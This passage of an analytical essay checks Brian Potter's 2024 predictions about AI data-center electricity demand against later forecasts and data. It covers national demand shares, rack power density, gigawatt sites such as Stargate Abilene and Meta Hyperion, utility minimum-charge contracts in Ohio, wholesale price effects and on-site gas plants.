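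The claim that consumption would more than triple looks more likely to prove right than the 4.5% claim. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours would be 2.8 to 4 times the 2022 level, which is itself uncertain. Potter treats the two claims as one forecast, but the first could easily come true without the second.

A 20% share of electricity within a few years now looks far too high for the world and too early for the United States. No American forecast for 2030 in the table reaches 20%. The laboratory's upper bound is 15.3%, and EPRI's highest scenario is 17%. But BloombergNEF's forecast of 194 gigawatts would take data centers to about 20% in 2035, so a mainstream research firm now expects roughly the share Potter treated as extreme, though about five years later. Utilities expect even more. Their forecasts, which S&P Global surveyed in March 2026, total nearly 1,350 terawatt-hours by 2035.

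Potter's middle position therefore holds for both the country and the world, and the data also support the substantial rise he expected.

### Koomey's case for caution

Koomey accepts that data centers are using more electricity, but he thinks people believe the largest forecasts too readily. He co-wrote the laboratory's 2024 report, which projected that American data centers' use would roughly double or triple by 2028. He argues that analysts have overestimated the electricity use of information technology for decades, and that the future amount of computing and its future efficiency are both uncertain. Duplicate applications may inflate the forecasts further. He also notes that data centers used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so even fast growth starts from a small base. He made much the same case in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data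 Centers* (2025).

He wrote the 2026 report for regulators, who decide what utilities may build. London Economics International (2025), in a review for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, explains that if a utility expands its system for data centers that never arrive, its other customers probably pay for the expansion. Because each data center is so large, an error that would hardly matter for an ordinary customer can ruin an investment plan.

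One objection to Koomey's warning is that it fits the years before 2020 better than the years since. The 2016 forecast of flat demand would have been far too low for 2023, and builders have recently added more capacity than BloombergNEF expected. A regulator who discounts every high forecast because Huber and Mills were wrong in 1999 could end up with too few power plants, which take longer to build than data centers.

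That reply is strong on construction but weaker on electricity use. American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, at the low end of the range the laboratory had projected, partly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips than it thought. Growth in worldwide use in 2025 matched the IEA's projection. The recent figures that exceeded forecasts have mostly been for capacity, measured in gigawatts, and a regulator still has to ask how much of that capacity the computers will use.

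## What gigawatt-scale sites demand of the US power system

Whatever happens to national demand, Potter expects individual sites to need more power even as chips become more efficient. He writes in *How to Build an AI Data Center* that a rack might draw one kilowatt in the early 2000s, and that a typical one drew 5 to 10 by 2024. A rack with 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw more than 40 kilowatts, and the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 chips, draws 120. Each chip's share of the power rose by about a third, from 1.25 kilowatts to 1.67, while the number of chips in a rack more than doubled. Epoch AI explains that manufacturers pack chips this tightly so that they can exchange data quickly.

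Potter writes that ordinary air cooling can handle racks of up to 20 to 30 kilowatts, or perhaps 50 with heat exchangers at the back. Operators can keep using air by spreading the racks out, but according to one design guide he cites, the computers might then fill only 10% of the floor. Piping liquid to the chips avoids this. Most existing buildings can't supply enough power to such dense racks or remove their heat, and Meta canceled several data center projects to redesign them for AI.

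Denser racks don't make a site larger, though, because a company could put the same computing into fewer racks and a smaller building. Sites grow only if companies want more computing than better chips can provide on the same power, and since 2024 they have. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. In a year, then, the largest site's computing grows by a factor of about 3.3 and its power by about 2.3, so computing per watt improves by roughly 43%. This growth matches Potter's prediction, though the data cover only two years and a handful of sites.

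### A one-gigawatt site

In 2024, Potter illustrated the scale of data centers with a nuclear-powered campus that Amazon had bought. It had one 48-megawatt data center and room to grow to 960 megawatts. Ten years earlier, nearly all data centers had used less than 10 megawatts.

A site that draws one gigawatt in total and has a PUE of 1.1 supplies about 909 megawatts to its computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each building at that site has 103 megawatts for computing and room for about 50,000 chips of this kind, or 2.06 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 909 megawatts would run about 441,000 chips. Dividing the 909 megawatts among racks of 120 kilowatts gives some 7,600 racks and about 545,000 chips, which is too many because it leaves no power for other equipment, such as storage and the network that links the racks.

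A PUE of 1.1 may also be too low for planning. Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates 200 megawatts of computing at Abilene with about 300 for the whole facility. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt site would have 667 megawatts for computing and about 324,000 chips. The 300 megawatts is probably the most the facility could draw, when the chillers are working hardest. Average overhead should be lower, but the utility has to be able to supply the maximum.

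Running flat out all year, the site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, about 0.2% of the roughly 4,100 that the United States used in 2024. This is how many such sites it would take to reach larger shares:

| Share of 2024 US electricity | Energy (TWh) | Sites running flat out | Sites averaging 70% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 205 | 23 | 33 |
| 10% | 410 | 47 | 67 |
| 20% | 820 | 94 | 134 |

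American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, as much as 22 one-gigawatt sites would use running at full power all year. As national electricity use grows, it will take more sites to account for any given share of it.

### Abilene, Hyperion and the plans beyond them

Crews began clearing land for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at the end of May 2024, about three weeks before the Institute for Progress published Potter's essay. They started clearing land for Meta's Hyperion site in rural Louisiana that December. Epoch AI tracks both sites using satellite images and company statements. Its power figures include only IT power, which is the power available to servers, networking and storage.

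| Site | Operating | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW (November 2026) | Complete at 824 MW |
| Meta Hyperion | 0 MW (November 2026) | 1,117 MW at end of 2028, 2,064 MW at end of 2029 |
| Stargate Frontier, near Abilene | 0 MW (July 2026) | 1,400 MW |

The Abilene figure is partly an estimate. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI inferred from the pace of earlier buildings that the last two would be running by November. It reports that the full site needs about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead, and that OpenAI has dropped a plan to expand it to 2.1 gigawatts.

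The Hyperion projections come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* and are well below what Meta has announced. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the campus will eventually have 5 gigawatts of IT capacity. The Frontier figures are from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a lease for an even larger site, which would use 2% of the country's 2024 electricity if it ran at full power all year. Potter's 960 megawatts was the size of a planned site in 2024, but a finished site is now roughly that size and plans are five or ten times as large.

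Companies often describe these places as training sites, which is only partly accurate. Meta's Hyperion is to be its largest training cluster, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. But OpenAI used the first racks at Abilene, which arrived in 2025, both to train models and to run them. Epoch AI found that even within research and development, the final training runs that produce finished models take a small share of spending on computation at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest includes experiments and failed jobs. This evidence doesn't show how a given site divides its electricity, but the division makes little difference to the utility, since chips that finish a training run can go straight on to other work.

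Training affects how concentrated power demand is. Epoch AI thinks companies probably won't need to split training runs among distant sites in the next couple of years, because single sites are growing fast enough. Splitting runs would let companies use smaller amounts of spare power in several places.

### Buildings that are ready before their power

A site that uses 0.2% of the nation's electricity can overwhelm the local power system. When Potter wrote, data centers used almost 18% of Ireland's electricity and bought 24% of the electricity Virginia Power sold. Dublin had stopped accepting new data centers until 2028, and a county in Northern Virginia had rejected an application over power concerns for the first time. In a more extreme case, Meta and the utility Entergy plan ten gas plants for Hyperion with a combined capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, which is more than 30% of Louisiana's existing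 grid capacity according to Fortune (2026).

Potter gives several reasons why the grid can't respond quickly. American utilities are building very little transmission by historical standards. New power plants wait in interconnection queues while grid operators study how each one would affect the lines and what upgrades it would need. Data centers run around the clock, so a utility can't easily move their demand to hours when the lines have spare capacity. A transmission line may also outlast the data center that needed it by decades, which makes utilities reluctant to build one for a single customer.

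As a result, companies can build data centers faster than they can get power for them. An energy consultant quoted in the essay estimated that building a data center takes one to two years and put the wait for power at "three years to none". The construction estimate has held up even though the sites are now ten times larger. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less.

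Satellite images of Meta's Hyperion campus from September 2026 show three finished buildings with their cooling nearly installed. Epoch AI expects the first computing capacity by the end of 2028, when Entergy plans to have two gas plants running next to the campus. If that is right, some buildings will sit idle for about two years after they are finished. However, Epoch AI bases its date on the power plants, and Meta could start some buildings earlier if Entergy can spare power from the existing grid.

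Abilene mostly avoided the wait. The site had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and later expanded, which could serve the first two buildings. The developer installed gas turbines beside them and built a one-gigawatt substation while the other buildings went up. The first building was running 16 months after land clearing began.

### Paying for power whether or not it is used

Utilities want data centers to commit to paying for most of the power they reserve, so that other customers don't have to pay for unused lines. Potter mentions an Ohio utility that had just asked to make data centers pay for 90%.

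That utility was AEP Ohio, which filed its request in May 2024. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center subsidiary and others proposed a rival settlement that October. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the rival plan would have shifted more of the cost onto households. The counsel's office, which represents residential customers, backed AEP Ohio's version in the dispute. In July 2025, the state's utility regulator sided with AEP Ohio and required it to end its moratorium on connecting new data centers (PUCO, 2025).

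The approved minimum is 85%, slightly below the figure Potter reported. According to AEP, it lasts for 12 years, including a ramp-up of up to four, and a company that cancels has to pay an exit fee. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts but peaks at 50 now pays for 85, up from 65 under the old minimum. The charge is for capacity, so Potter's statement that data centers have to "buy 90% of the electricity" is slightly imprecise. Smaller data centers get easier terms.

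The commission refused opponents' request to reconsider, citing 30,000 megawatts of potential data center demand, News From The States reported. In April 2026, it approved a minimum monthly charge for new data center customers on top of the existing rules, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

These contracts discourage companies from reserving power they don't expect to use and protect other customers if a project fails early. The protection is weaker in the long run, because lines and power plants usually last much longer than 12 years. Meta's agreement with Entergy runs for 20 years, and Entergy says Meta will pay the full cost of its infrastructure over that period. After that, how much other customers owe depends on whether Meta stays.

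Potter also writes that Duke Energy, "which supplies power to Northern Virginia", had introduced minimum purchases, but the main utility in Northern Virginia is Dominion Energy. Duke serves the Carolinas and several other states. Grid Status, which tracks electricity markets, attributes the growth in demand in Dominion's territory to data centers, and Potter's own figure for Virginia Power, an older name for Dominion's utility there, is consistent with this. Duke may well have introduced such terms in its own territory, so the mistake doesn't affect his general point.

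### Wholesale prices and crowded lines

Potter returned to transmission in *What’s Happening to Wholesale Electricity Prices?* (Construction Physics, 2025). Wholesale prices, which utilities pay for electricity in bulk, vary by location. When a line from a windy region to a city is full, the grid operator has to run a more expensive plant near the city, so the price rises there and stays low in the windy region. The gap between the two prices measures congestion.

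Potter used prices from 17 trading hubs. Slashdot's *What's Happening To Wholesale Electricity Prices?* reports that he found wholesale prices have nearly doubled since 2020. They peaked in 2022 at two to four times their 2020 level, then partly fell back. Consumer electricity prices rose 35%. Price gaps caused by grid congestion widened in most regions, especially in New York, on the central plains and in PJM, the grid that covers Virginia, Ohio and much of the mid-Atlantic. In parts of Oklahoma and Kansas, electricity still sold for $16 to $17 a megawatt-hour.

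Potter concludes that transmission is a growing bottleneck and that wholesale prices are probably a major reason consumers pay more. Neither his introduction nor his conclusion mentions data centers, so citing the analysis as proof that AI raised electricity prices goes beyond what he concluded. The timing doesn't fit that claim either, since much of the increase came before 2023, and EIA's *Wholesale electricity prices trended higher in 2021* (2022) attributes the first part of it mainly to natural gas.

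In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) tried to isolate the effect of data centers by simulating which power plants would run in each hour with and without data centers. They estimate that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average nationwide, which is small compared with a near doubling, and by much more near the large clusters. For 2028, they project prices up about 20% under a moderate buildout and 50% if developers complete the proposed sites and use them heavily.

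In PJM, the effect may already be large. The wholesale price of power there rose from $77.78 to $136.53 a megawatt-hour in a year, and the grid's independent market monitor blamed data centers and PJM's handling of their demand, according to *Power prices on America's largest grid rose 76%*. PJM had stopped taking applications from new power plants in 2022 because of its backlog. Higher demand would have raised prices in any case, but refusing applications kept out some supply that might have lowered them again.

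### Is power still the limit?

In 2024, Potter called available power "fast becoming the binding constraint" on data center construction, and Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Since then, the record for power at a single site has more than doubled every year. The shortage has therefore limited construction less than "binding" suggests, though sites might have grown faster without it.

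Potter leans toward the view that the US lacks ways to deliver electricity more than it lacks electricity itself. He quotes a data center owner who said the country was nearly "out of power" for new sites and blamed transmission. American demand averages about 470 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expects AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which it considers manageable. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so many plants are partly idle at most other times.

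If power is short only at certain hours, data centers can help by using less of it then. Epoch AI describes sites cutting their load sharply 1 to 5% of the time, or about 90 to 440 hours a year, in return for power they couldn't otherwise get. This would weaken Potter's objection that data centers have little room to shift load. It also looks much cheaper than waiting. Abilene cost an estimated $31.2 billion, or about $6.2 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. Shutting the whole site down 5% of the time would waste roughly $310 million of equipment time a year, while waiting a year for power with the equipment installed would waste the full $6.2 billion. But Epoch AI says developers might try this when they are desperate for power, which suggests it is not yet routine.

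Companies have been quicker to build their own power plants. Potter expected experiments with solar and wind microgrids, fuel cells and small nuclear reactors, but developers have mostly chosen gas turbines and engines. Data centers in Texas now hold permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas, according to *Texas Clears the Way...* (Thomas, 2026). One permitted plant will serve Stargate Frontier with 620 gas engines. The plant's capacity of 2,582 megawatts is almost twice the site's projected IT power, probably because a site that generates its own electricity needs spare engines as well as power for cooling.

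*How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants planned nationwide for data centers' own supply. That is one and a half times the total US data center capacity BloombergNEF forecasts for 2030, so developers will probably never build much of it. The Texas permits are better evidence, and Frontier is already under construction.

On-site gas partly supports the delivery argument. Developers would have little reason to generate their own power if they could get a grid connection just as fast, and a plant beside the data center needs no new transmission line. But they are also adding generation, which would be unnecessary if existing plants could always serve them. Louisiana needs new plants for Hyperion even though the site will be on Entergy's grid. Spare capacity elsewhere may be enough for a few hundred megawatts in a well-connected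 place, but a multi-gigawatt campus can need both new lines and new plants.

A company that generates its own power still needs a permit. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in the fall of 2026, then approved about 5 gigawatts in one week in November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised during the campaign to pause all data center permits until the state adopts new safeguards.
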